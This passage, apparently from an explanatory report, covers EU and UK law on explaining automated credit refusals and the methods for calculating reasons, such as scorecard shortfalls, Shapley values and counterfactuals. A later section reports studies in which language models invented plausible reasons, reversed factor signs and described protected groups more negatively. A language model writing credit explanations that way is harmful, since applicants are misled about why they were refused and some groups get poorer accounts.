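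The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed her credit standing as very good, yet the assessment actually used had led to her being refused. An explanation of a different calculation from the one that decided the case doesn't help the client, however clearly the firm has written it. The court asked the CJEU how much of an explanation CK could demand and whether trade secrets limited it.

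### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision-making worked and of the result in her case. The firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach that result. The description must be concise and easy for her to understand.

The Court derived this from the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets a person give her point of view and contest a decision, and she can do neither effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Disclosing only overall weights is therefore hard to defend, because a list of what usually matters does not explain why a particular person was refused.

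The CJEU considered that sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list, which included the formula, would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. The Court did not ban formulas, though, and its objection barely applies to one as simple as the electrician's scorecard.

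A firm also cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complex. The CFPB took the same view in a 2022 circular that it later withdrew, but the rule here comes from a court judgment, which an agency cannot withdraw.

At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how the firm used them. The press release is not binding, but the judgment itself requires a description of the "procedure and principles", which a bare list of data could hardly provide.

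The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far changes in her data would have changed the result. In the electrician's case, the bank could write that she would have passed without the missed payment, or with card use of 40% instead of 85%. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it does not reveal the formula or the other weights.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a comment from a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, calls this a good method. However, the Court left it optional and gave no instructions for using it. Many different changes could have reversed the same refusal, so a firm that may choose which to report can tell the truth and still leave out the fact the applicant would most want to dispute. The judgment also does not require the change to be one the applicant can make.

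CK could demand the profile that the agency sent to the telephone operator, as part of her personal data, if the agency had withheld it. If her two results differed, the explanation of the logic had to include the reason for the difference.

The case then returned to the court in Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law but the national court decides the dispute. By then CK had been trying for more than five years to enforce a judgment she had won over a contract worth €10 a month. Few refused applicants would persist that long, so the duty's effect depends heavily on firms complying without a lawsuit and on data protection authorities pressing those that do not.

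### Who decides whether a trade secret prevents an explanation

The GDPR's preamble says that a person's access to information should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but that this should not lead a firm to withhold all information from her. Austria's data protection law had gone further, generally giving a person no right of access if access would compromise a business secret.

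The CJEU ruled that a country cannot fix the result in advance like this. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but only as much as she needs to exercise her rights effectively.

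This takes the decision away from the party that gains most from secrecy. The information should stay secret after the firm hands it over, because staff of data protection authorities have a legal duty of confidentiality. The authority can also check whether the firm's explanation matches what its system did. CK could not easily do this herself, because the list of scores the expert wanted consists of other people's data.

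The Court requires someone to compare the agency's interests with the applicant's but doesn't say how much each should count. An agency might say that its weights are valuable because rivals don't know them, while an applicant might answer that she can't show a factor was unfair without knowing its weight.

In most cases the conflict should be smaller than agencies have claimed. Explaining plainly why one person failed rarely requires a formula, and the Court does not demand one. Counterfactual explanations reveal something about a model's thresholds, and a rival that collected enough of them could begin to reconstruct the model, but one letter to an applicant reveals very little.

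### Consumer credit decisions in which a machine plays a part

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) closes much of the gap left by the GDPR. Article 18(8) gives consumers rights whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". These rights apply regardless of whether a loan officer made the final decision or how strongly the officer relied on the score. Górski points out that this threshold is much lower than the one in the SCHUFA case. Since most lenders calculate scores by computer, the article should cover most consumer loan applications.

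The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which has three parts:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- an opportunity to express her own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The lender must tell her about these rights. If it rejects her application, it must inform her without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her so and explain her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. This notice need not include the reasons for the rejection. Unlike an applicant under the American federal rules, a European consumer can have a person reconsider the decision, but she must ask for both the review and the explanation.

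Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask how the lender assessed her even if she gets the loan, for example because she suspects that a wrong record has raised her interest rate. The article sets no deadline for the explanation, and a lender that has properly reviewed a refusal may uphold it.

How much detail the lender must give is uncertain. According to Górski, an explanation of the "logic" could mean anything from a bare statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. He considers the GDPR's similar wording an important guide to the directive. If national courts agree, the CJEU's 2025 judgment rules out both extremes, and a lender will have to describe what it did with the consumer's data in terms she can follow.

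The directive also limits what a lender may consider, which gives the consumer grounds for a challenge. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. If the lender mentions her social network contacts in its explanation, she will know that it broke the law.

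Article 18(8) would not cover the electrician's van loan. It protects only consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession, and she wants the van for work. She would be covered if she borrowed the same amount for her own kitchen. Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 are also outside the directive.

A directive takes effect through national legislation, so a consumer relies on her own country's version, which may add details such as a deadline. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt their laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026. If her country has missed the adoption date, she generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private bank, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Her GDPR rights do not depend on whether her country has adopted the directive.

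### Does the AI Act add anything for borrowers?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

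A person can invoke Article 86 if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text published by the compliance firm Prighter, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the system did not decide alone. Article 86 does not give her a right to a review, but someone who believes that a firm has broken the Act can complain to the authority that enforces it.

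The model must also count as an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people, so a scorecard whose points bank staff set by hand may not qualify. The consumer credit directive covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it involves an AI system.

Whether Article 86 helps people who apply for consumer credit is disputed. Its third paragraph limits it to cases where, and to the extent that, other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, because Article 18(8) of the directive already entitles consumers to an explanation. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, lists credit first among the everyday services that make such a right essential.

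Górski is probably right about the ordinary case, in which a bank refuses a consumer because of her assessed creditworthiness. But the phrase "to the extent" suggests that the other right replaces Article 86 only where both cover the same information. The directive requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, while Article 86 covers the main elements of the whole decision. If a bank's model found a consumer creditworthy but the bank refused her for another reason, Article 86 might still entitle her to learn more.

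The electrician's van loan is a stronger example. She is not a consumer under the directive, and if the loan officer properly considered her file, the GDPR does not entitle her to an account of the model's logic. No other EU right to an explanation then seems to cover her. Article 86 would cover her, but not a company, because Annex III refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons, whatever they want the money for.

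### Did the EU postpone Article 86?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessment among the affected uses.

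Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone it. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and most duties of suppliers and deployers, including what a supplier must tell a bank about its model (Article 13) and how people must be able to oversee it (Article 14). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation neither changes it nor lists it among the postponed provisions. Another law firm's note, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

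In practice, though, few borrowers are likely to benefit from it soon, because a bank could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules in Article 6 apply in December 2027. This argument is not very convincing, since Annex III already lists the systems, and the European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of standards and authorities, but a bank can explain a refusal without either.

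The amended Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers such as banks. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use or introduced by a bank before that date, until someone significantly redesigns it from then on. The preamble extends the exemption to further copies of an unchanged system sold later.

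The article on this grace period refers to "this Regulation" as a whole. A court may still decide that the grace period does not limit the rights of people affected by decisions, because the preamble discusses it in terms of product requirements and certification for suppliers. Until a court rules, the electrician would be unwise to rely on Article 86, and a bank that wants to avoid that article has a reason to introduce its new model early.

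### The proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR

The July 2026 regulation does not change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A separate proposal, which the European Commission published in November 2025, would rephrase Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may take solely automated decisions. It would also let a firm treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

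This would remove a doubt for lenders, because under the present wording an applicant can argue that a bank does not "need" to automate a refusal that a loan officer could have handled. Supporters can say that this reading forces banks to add a human step of little value. But banks might also stop using human reviewers in cases where the reviewers do correct mistakes, and applicants would then have to request a review after the refusal.

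The Commission's text would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, and Article 15(1)(h) would still entitle applicants to an explanation. The current Article 22 and the CJEU's two judgments apply unless and until the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules on automated decisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

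Before the change, a British firm needed one of the same three permissions as a firm in the EU. Now it may generally make solely automated decisions if it has a lawful basis for processing the data and provides certain safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. A lender that makes decisions based on income, debts and payment history can therefore automate its refusals without showing that automation is necessary or obtaining explicit consent.

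The safeguards apply when a firm makes a "significant" decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects, without meaningful human involvement. The firm must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. She can still use her right of access to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

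When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a firm must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. If the loan officer handling the electrician's £12,000 application saw only her score and clicked "refuse", the safeguards should apply, but they do not if he studied her accounts and could have approved the loan. The government can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation.

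British courts may take account of CJEU judgments given after 2020, but they don't have to follow them. They could adopt the "procedure and principles" standard, because the British right of access uses the same key words as the European one. They could also decline to follow the SCHUFA ruling and hold that a credit agency makes no decision when a bank uses its score. An applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank may not know how the agency calculated the score.

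When a person takes a real part in the decision, British rules protect borrowers less than the EU's. Neither the EU's consumer credit directive nor the AI Act gives a borrower rights against a British bank lending in the United Kingdom. If the loan officer properly considered the electrician's file, the electrician can obtain her data and have errors corrected, but the new safeguards do not entitle her to an explanation or a review of the decision.

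The rights differ as follows:

| Right | Trigger | Content | Remedy | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand | Human intervention, her point of view and a challenge, where the firm relies on contract or consent; complaint to the data protection authority or court action | 2018 |
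| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | Her point of view; review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, if the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights and no other EU law gives her the right | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | No right to a review; complaint to the enforcing authority | 2 August 2026, but probably not for existing systems until a significant redesign after 2 December 2027 |
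| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, about the logic involved | Representations, human intervention and a challenge; complaint to the Information Commissioner or court action | 5 February 2026 in its present form |

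## How are reasons calculated from a credit model?

A credit model produces a score or a probability, so a lender that wants to explain a refusal has to work out which facts about the applicant led to that number. Most methods do this by comparing her with other people. An income of £31,000 counts against her if the people who got loans earned £40,000, and in her favour if they earned £25,000. The lender must therefore decide whom to compare her with before it can calculate the reasons.

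### Reasons from a points scorecard

On a scorecard, the comparison is simple subtraction. The CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B describes two example methods. In the first, the lender averages the points on each row for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. The reasons are the rows on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses averages for all applicants. A lender can calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or later, when using it.

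The table applies both methods to the electrician, who scored 140 points when she needed 180. The averages are invented.

| Item | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years with the bank | 60 | 40 | None | 35 | None |
| Yearly income | 45 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 10 |
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 50 | 35 | 55 | 40 |
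| Missed payments in two years | 20 | 45 | 25 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 185 | 45 | 225 | 85 |

Both methods select card use and the missed payment, but they rank them differently. Card use ranks first when she is compared with people who barely pass, because many of them have also missed a payment. The missed payment ranks first when she is compared with all applicants, since most have a clean record. A bank that names two reasons sends her the same letter with either method, but a bank that named only one would have to choose between card use and the missed payment.

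Some lenders use a third comparison, setting refused applicants against the best or nearly the best possible values. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice as common. Measured that way, the electrician lost 35 points on income, although she earns almost as much as the average applicant. Rows with many points available produce large shortfalls for nearly everyone. Nair and colleagues consider a middling value such as the median more reasonable. Whichever value a lender uses, the results have to resemble those of one of the CFPB's two methods.

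Subtraction works here because a scorecard is additive, meaning the points on one row do not depend on any other row. It also works for any formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weight for missed payments is 0.4, and the applicant has three and the comparison applicant has one, missed payments contribute 0.8 to the difference between their scores.

### Two factors that reinforce each other

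Machine-learned models are rarely additive. Suppose a nurse with high card use and a short credit history applies for a loan, and the bank's model treats the combination as much riskier than either fact alone. The bank compares her with a reference profile, an otherwise identical applicant with low card use and a long history whom it would approve.

Credit models usually add up effects in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A default probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and one of 20% to about −1.39. The bank approves applicants whose default probability is no higher than 20%. With invented figures, the model gives these results:

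| Card use | Credit history | Log-odds of default | Probability of default | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (reference profile) | Long | −2.0 | 12% | Approve |
| High | Long | −1.0 | 27% | Refuse |
| Low | Short | −1.5 | 18% | Approve |
| High (the nurse) | Short | 0.5 | 62% | Refuse |

The nurse's log-odds are 2.5 higher than those of the reference profile. High card use alone adds 1.0 and a short history alone adds 0.5. The remaining 1.0 appears only when both are present. If the bank starts from the reference profile and changes card use first, card use accounts for 1.0 and history for 1.5. If it changes history first, history accounts for 0.5 and card use for 2.0. Both calculations are correct, but history matters more in the first and card use matters more in the second.

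The Shapley value is each factor's average contribution over the possible orders. Card use gets the average of 1.0 and 2.0, which is 1.5, and history gets the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1.0. The two shares add up to 2.5.

For any number of factors, the share of factor k is

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors other than k, including the empty set. |S| is the number of factors in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. To find v(S), the bank builds a mixed record, with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference values for all the others, and takes the model's log-odds for that record. The second bracket is the effect of switching factor k to the applicant's value after the factors in S have been switched. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly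 the factors in S come before k. With two factors, each fraction is one half, as in the nurse's case. With three, the fraction is one third when k comes first, one third when it comes last, and one sixth for each of the two sets S that contain a single factor.

The formula comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should divide what they gain by working together, and proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total gain, a member who never adds anything must get nothing, and two members who always add the same amount must get equal shares. Finally, if the members play two games, each member's share in the combined game must equal the sum of that member's shares in the two games.

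These conditions make the division consistent, but splitting the extra 1.0 equally is still a convention that the bank's model does not require. A lender that assigned it all to card use would also account for the full difference of 2.5, but would tell the nurse that card use mattered four times as much as history instead of one and a half times as much.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, turned the Shapley value into a procedure for writing adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

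The lender first groups inputs that measure nearly the same thing. For example, the number of accounts 30 days late, the number 60 days late and the total amount overdue all describe late payment. Without grouping, combining the applicant's values with a reference profile's can produce an impossible record, such as one with more card debt than total debt. The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them is unreliable. Grouping also gives the applicant one reason she can understand instead of three overlapping ones.

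Next, the lender chooses a reference profile from the records it would approve. It can use one profile for all refused applicants or a different one for each. The procedure works with any approved profile, and Nair and colleagues do not specify which to use, although the choice affects the shares.

The lender then uses the formula above to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference profile among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. It could divide the difference in probabilities instead. In the nurse's case, card use would then account for 59% of the difference rather than 60%, and the order of the reasons would not change. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because developers typically fit such models on that scale.

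Their version of the Shapley value, Baseline Shapley, can be calculated from just the model's output for each mixed record. With n factors there are 2ⁿ such records, or 32 for five factors and about a million for twenty. The best-known alternative, SHAP, fills in the missing values from a population of applicants and averages the results. It explains how the applicant's prediction differs from the average prediction, so it resembles the CFPB's second method. A comparison with someone who just passed resembles the first. On a purely additive scorecard, the order of the changes makes no difference, so Baseline Shapley reproduces the first method exactly if the lender averages the shares over all applicants just above the pass mark.

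Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten inputs whose distributions came from credit bureau data. They trained a neural network to predict default within 18 months and refused applicants with a predicted probability above 25%. They set the reference profile at the 75th percentile of each input, which gave it a default probability of 1.6%.

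One refused applicant had a default probability of 29.4%. The age of her oldest credit account made up 59% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit enquiries made up 36%. A second applicant had a default probability of 85.8%. When each input had its own share, three measures of late payment received 31%, 29% and 17%, and the age of the oldest account received 27%. A letter listing the four largest reasons would have mentioned late payment three times. When related inputs were grouped, late payment received 76% and the age of the oldest account 30%. These shares add up to more than 100% because her balances counted slightly in her favour.

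The example shows how the calculation works, but the data were simulated and no applicant received a letter. Nair and colleagues also require that the model's predicted risk never fall as, for example, missed payments rise. Without this constraint, a bank might have to tell an applicant that she had too few missed payments. In their test, the constraint did not reduce accuracy, which they measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. On new records, the constrained network had an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one.

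### Which change would have led to approval?

A Shapley share measures how much a factor contributed to the difference between two scores, but not whether changing that factor would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision.

The two obvious candidate reasons for the nurse's refusal are her high card use and her short credit history. If her card use were low and her history still short, her default probability would be about 18%, and the bank would approve her. If her history were long and her card use still high, it would be about 27%, and the bank would still refuse her, even though credit history accounts for 40% of the difference. If a notice listed both factors, she might wait several years for her history to lengthen and then be refused again.

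The approval limit determines which changes are enough, but it doesn't affect the Shapley shares as long as the reference profile stays the same. Either change would be enough if the bank approved applicants up to 30%, but she would need both if it approved them only up to 15%. Her shares would be 1.5 and 1.0 in all three cases.

A useful counterfactual must also describe a change the person can make. The nurse can reduce her card use by paying off debt, though perhaps not quickly. She can lengthen her credit history only by waiting. Some changes also cause others. Opening another card would raise her total limit and so reduce the share of it in use, but the application would add an enquiry to her file and the new card would lower the average age of her accounts.

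Nair and colleagues describe how a lender could search for such changes. They argue that the most favourable comparison for the applicant is the nearest record on the approval side of the boundary, because it requires the smallest change. If she can change only some of the inputs, the lender can search among those alone. To define "nearest", though, someone has to decide how many percentage points of card use are equivalent to one year of history. A lender that measured distance differently might give her different advice.

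They also point out two difficulties. Each applicant gets her own comparison, which may be hard to explain to several customers at once. The boundary is an estimate, and it would be different if the model were trained on slightly different data. Even if the nurse's card use fell to the reference level, she would pass by only two percentage points. If equal cuts in card use have equal effects, she would have to go about 94% of the way there to reach the limit. A bank that tells her to pay off her cards should therefore add that doing so would have been just enough under its present model and does not guarantee that her next application will be approved.

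A lender can also combine the two methods by using the counterfactual record as the reference profile. For the nurse, that record has low card use and the same short credit history. Card use would then account for the entire difference in score, and credit history would no longer be one of her reasons because it is the same in both records.

### Reasons from boosted trees

Many lenders use boosted trees, which are sums of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. A tree sorts applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same value, so the score can jump between an applicant who uses 49.9% of her credit limits and one who uses 50.1%. Nair and colleagues argue that no one can justify such a jump to an applicant. Any approval cutoff also separates people who are almost identical, but with a smooth model the bank can at least truthfully say that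 their scores were almost the same. Scorecards that sort income or card use into bands have the same weakness. The jumps may be small in a sum of hundreds of trees.

Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, has since worked on boosted trees with Burakov. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) keeps the Baseline Shapley calculation but replaces the single reference profile with a group of approved applicants whose risk is just below the cutoff. They calculate the shares against each of these applicants and average them. They group the inputs into six blocks, so each comparison takes 64 model evaluations. Card balance, card limit and the share of the limit in use are in one block because any two of them determine the third.

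A lender has to group the inputs into blocks before it calculates their shares. TreeSHAP, a fast and popular way to calculate SHAP values for tree models, gives each input its own share, and adding those shares does not in general produce the correct share for a block. A large share for a block of credit card inputs could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, so the lender can't decide what to write in the notice from the block's share alone.

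Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on simulated credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk. Late payment was the leading factor for 57% of refused applicants, and card borrowing for 26%. The boosted trees and the true risk formula produced the same leading factor for 93% of refused applicants. When they trained the model with two other software packages, the leading factor stayed the same for at least 94% of them. The choice of reference applicants had a much larger effect on the leading factor.

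### Conditional weight of evidence

Their paper is mainly about a different quantity, which they intend for credit analysts. It builds on the weight of evidence, which scorecards have traditionally used. To calculate the weight of evidence for a band, a developer divides the share of defaulters who fall into it by the share of non-defaulters who do, and takes the natural logarithm. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters use more than 80% of their card limits, the weight of evidence for that band is log 3, or about 1.1. The scorecard multiplies this by a fitted weight to get the points.

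Everyone in the same band gets the same value. Using 85% of a card limit therefore counts as equally strong evidence about someone with fifteen years of punctual payments and someone with a two-year history and recent arrears. For the second person, the card use may add little to what the arrears already show.

Conditional weight of evidence measures what a factor adds once the analyst knows the rest of the applicant's record:

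W = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without that factor

In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, an applicant has a 10% chance of default based on everything in her record except her card borrowing. Including her card borrowing raises the chance to 20%. Her odds of default rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a ratio of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.81, is the value given to her card borrowing. The value is positive because her card borrowing makes her look riskier, and it would be negative if it made her look safer.

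The result depends on how common the applicant's level of card use is among otherwise similar people. Suppose the bank's model estimates the nurse's risk correctly. If half of the applicants with short histories like hers have high card use, their average default probability is about 40%, and learning that hers is high adds 0.9. If nine in ten have high card use, the average is about 58%, and learning that hers is high adds only 0.2. Her Shapley share for card use is 1.5 in both cases.

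This dependence makes the quantity unsuitable for adverse action notices, as Sudjianto and Burakov emphasise. Suppose a model contains two inputs that record the same late payment. Once the analyst knows one of them, the other adds nothing, so both have a conditional weight of evidence of zero. A lender that took its reasons from these values would leave out the late payment, even if it had caused the refusal. Averaging over every order in which the analyst could learn the facts solves this problem by giving each input half of the evidence. But the result would still measure how strongly the facts indicate default, whereas a notice has to name the factors that the lender scored.

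To estimate the quantity, a lender needs default probabilities with and without the factor. Sudjianto and Burakov compared three methods. In the direct method, the lender trains a second model on the same repayment data but leaves out the factor. In the projection method, the second model also leaves out the factor, but the lender trains it to reproduce the first model's predicted probabilities. In the third method, the lender finds applicants who resemble this one in everything except the factor, then counts how often this applicant's value for the factor occurs among those who defaulted and those who didn't.

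Each of the simulation's five runs used 300,000 records. Projection was the more accurate of the two methods that use a second model, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 depending on the factor, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for the direct method. When the true value for card borrowing or late payment was above 0.25 or below -0.25, projection got the sign right for at least 99% of applicants.

The simulated data also included a pattern designed to make ordinary weight of evidence fail, in which a short credit history lowers risk for people with high card use and raises it for people with very low card use. Ordinary weight of evidence got the direction of the history factor right in only 28% of the cases where it mattered, while projection got it right in 99%. This test makes projection look especially good, both because of that design and because the first model in the simulation was very accurate.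 Projection remains untested when the first model is wrong.

Weak factors were harder to measure. For instalment loans, the counting method had a typical error of 0.18 even at its best. Assuming that instalment loans never added evidence would have given a smaller error, about 0.09.

A lender sees repayments only from people it accepted. If it has always turned away most applicants with high card use, its repayment records contain few of them, and high card use looks more unusual and more alarming than it is among all applicants. In the simulation, this raised the evidence from card borrowing by an average of 0.54 for refused applicants, and the evidence from late payment by 0.74.

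Sudjianto and Burakov also tested the methods on 9,443 real records, published by the scoring company FICO, of home equity credit lines (loans secured on the borrower's house). They could check only whether the methods agreed, because the true evidence for these borrowers is unknown. The direct and projection estimates were closely correlated for card and other revolving debt (0.87) and for late payment (0.84), but only weakly for instalment loans (0.35). Both methods start from the same full model, so even close agreement is limited support for their accuracy.

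Other researchers combine existing methods. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from four sets of boosted trees and a neural network, using 32,581 public loan records. They calculated attributions for the combined model because no single component made the decision. They then averaged SHAP with LIME, a method that slightly alters the applicant's record many times and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but two random lists of ten would share about six, because the model had only 17 inputs. The methods' orders of importance agreed so weakly that chance could explain the agreement. Averaging two such rankings may hide a disagreement that the lender ought to investigate.

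### Turning the results into sentences

All these calculations produce a list of factors with positive and negative numbers. A lender can attach a standard sentence to each factor, or give the list to a language model and ask for an explanation in prose.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) describe the second approach in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They give the language model a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, the applicant's record next to the averages for accepted applicants, the three factors with the largest SHAP values, and rules for content and style. In one example based on German loan data, the text explains that the applicant asked for 48 months to repay, while approved applicants asked for about 18 on average. It also mentions a low account balance and says that the applicant's credit history counted in his favour. Most applicants would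 find this easier to follow than a table of SHAP values.

The language model should receive the calculated factors, not work them out itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compares the two roles. When language models had to rank the factors without a reference ranking, their rankings generally had little in common with those derived from the credit model. A language model is trained on a lot of text about what usually makes borrowers risky, so it can produce plausible reasons that had no part in the refusal being explained.

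A language model can misstate the reasons for a credit decision even when it is given the correct factors and careful instructions. Pratama and Tseng gave a model the four leading factors with their signs, restricted it to two or three sentences and told it to avoid figures. In one case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the calculation had them lowering it. This is a single case from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is little evidence of how often larger models make such mistakes. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a lender has to check the text after the model has written it.

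In the nurse's case, the check would confirm that the text names card use and credit history, presents both as counting against her and, if it ranks them, puts card use first. Any figures must match her file, and the text must not add a factor such as her income, which was the same as in the reference profile. It also must not promise that she will get the loan if she pays off her cards, because the Shapley shares contain no information about that. The bank would have to calculate that counterfactual separately, and even then it could only describe the decision it had already made.

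Software can do part of this check. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second program extracts the rank, sign and value of each factor from the finished text and compares them with the original SHAP results. It reports any mismatch so that the language model can revise the text. This should catch a reversed sign, but a program that checks only these three properties can miss an unsupported promise or a misleading tone.

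An explanation's tone and completeness matter because they can differ between groups of applicants. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions from four datasets on credit, employment and education. The models wrote each explanation with the person's sex, age or other protected characteristic included, left out, or swapped for another value. When the models were given the characteristic, they explained less to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively, even though the model behind the decision had never used that characteristic. Leaving it out removed most of these differences.

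A second kind of difference between groups remained because certain values in people's records led the language models to make false statements, and some groups had those values more often. A more accurate language model removed this difference but not the first, so a lender needs to choose an accurate language model and withhold protected characteristics from it.

A federal notice in the United States only has to list the factors, so a bank can avoid most of this risk by using standard sentences. Generated text is more useful in the European Union, where a list of factors alone may not be enough.

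## Do the calculated reasons describe what the model did?

A refusal letter can be clear and specific and still be wrong about the model. American law requires the principal reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure actually applied. A lender that calculates its reasons therefore needs to know how faithful they are, meaning how accurately they represent what the model did in the applicant's case.

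Plausible reasons may be wrong, and the lender usually has no list of correct reasons to compare them with. Researchers instead change the applicant's record, run the model again and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published tests of this kind and proved that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### Three tests that can disagree

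Let s(x) be the model's score for an applicant with record x, where a higher score supports the refusal. The first test, infidelity, checks whether the shares given to the factors predict how the score changes. The tester makes many changes to the record, each written as I, and calculates

Infidelity = average of [ φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

Here φ·I is the predicted fall in the score, found by multiplying each factor's share by the size of its change and adding the results. The inner bracket is the actual fall. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

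Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ignore the shares and look only at R, the set of factors that the explanation names:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency figure, meaning that the score stays high with the named factors alone, and a high comprehensiveness figure, meaning that the score drops a long way without them. Researchers devised both tests for text, where they can delete words. A credit model needs a value for every input, so a tester "removes" a factor by replacing its value with the one in a reference profile.

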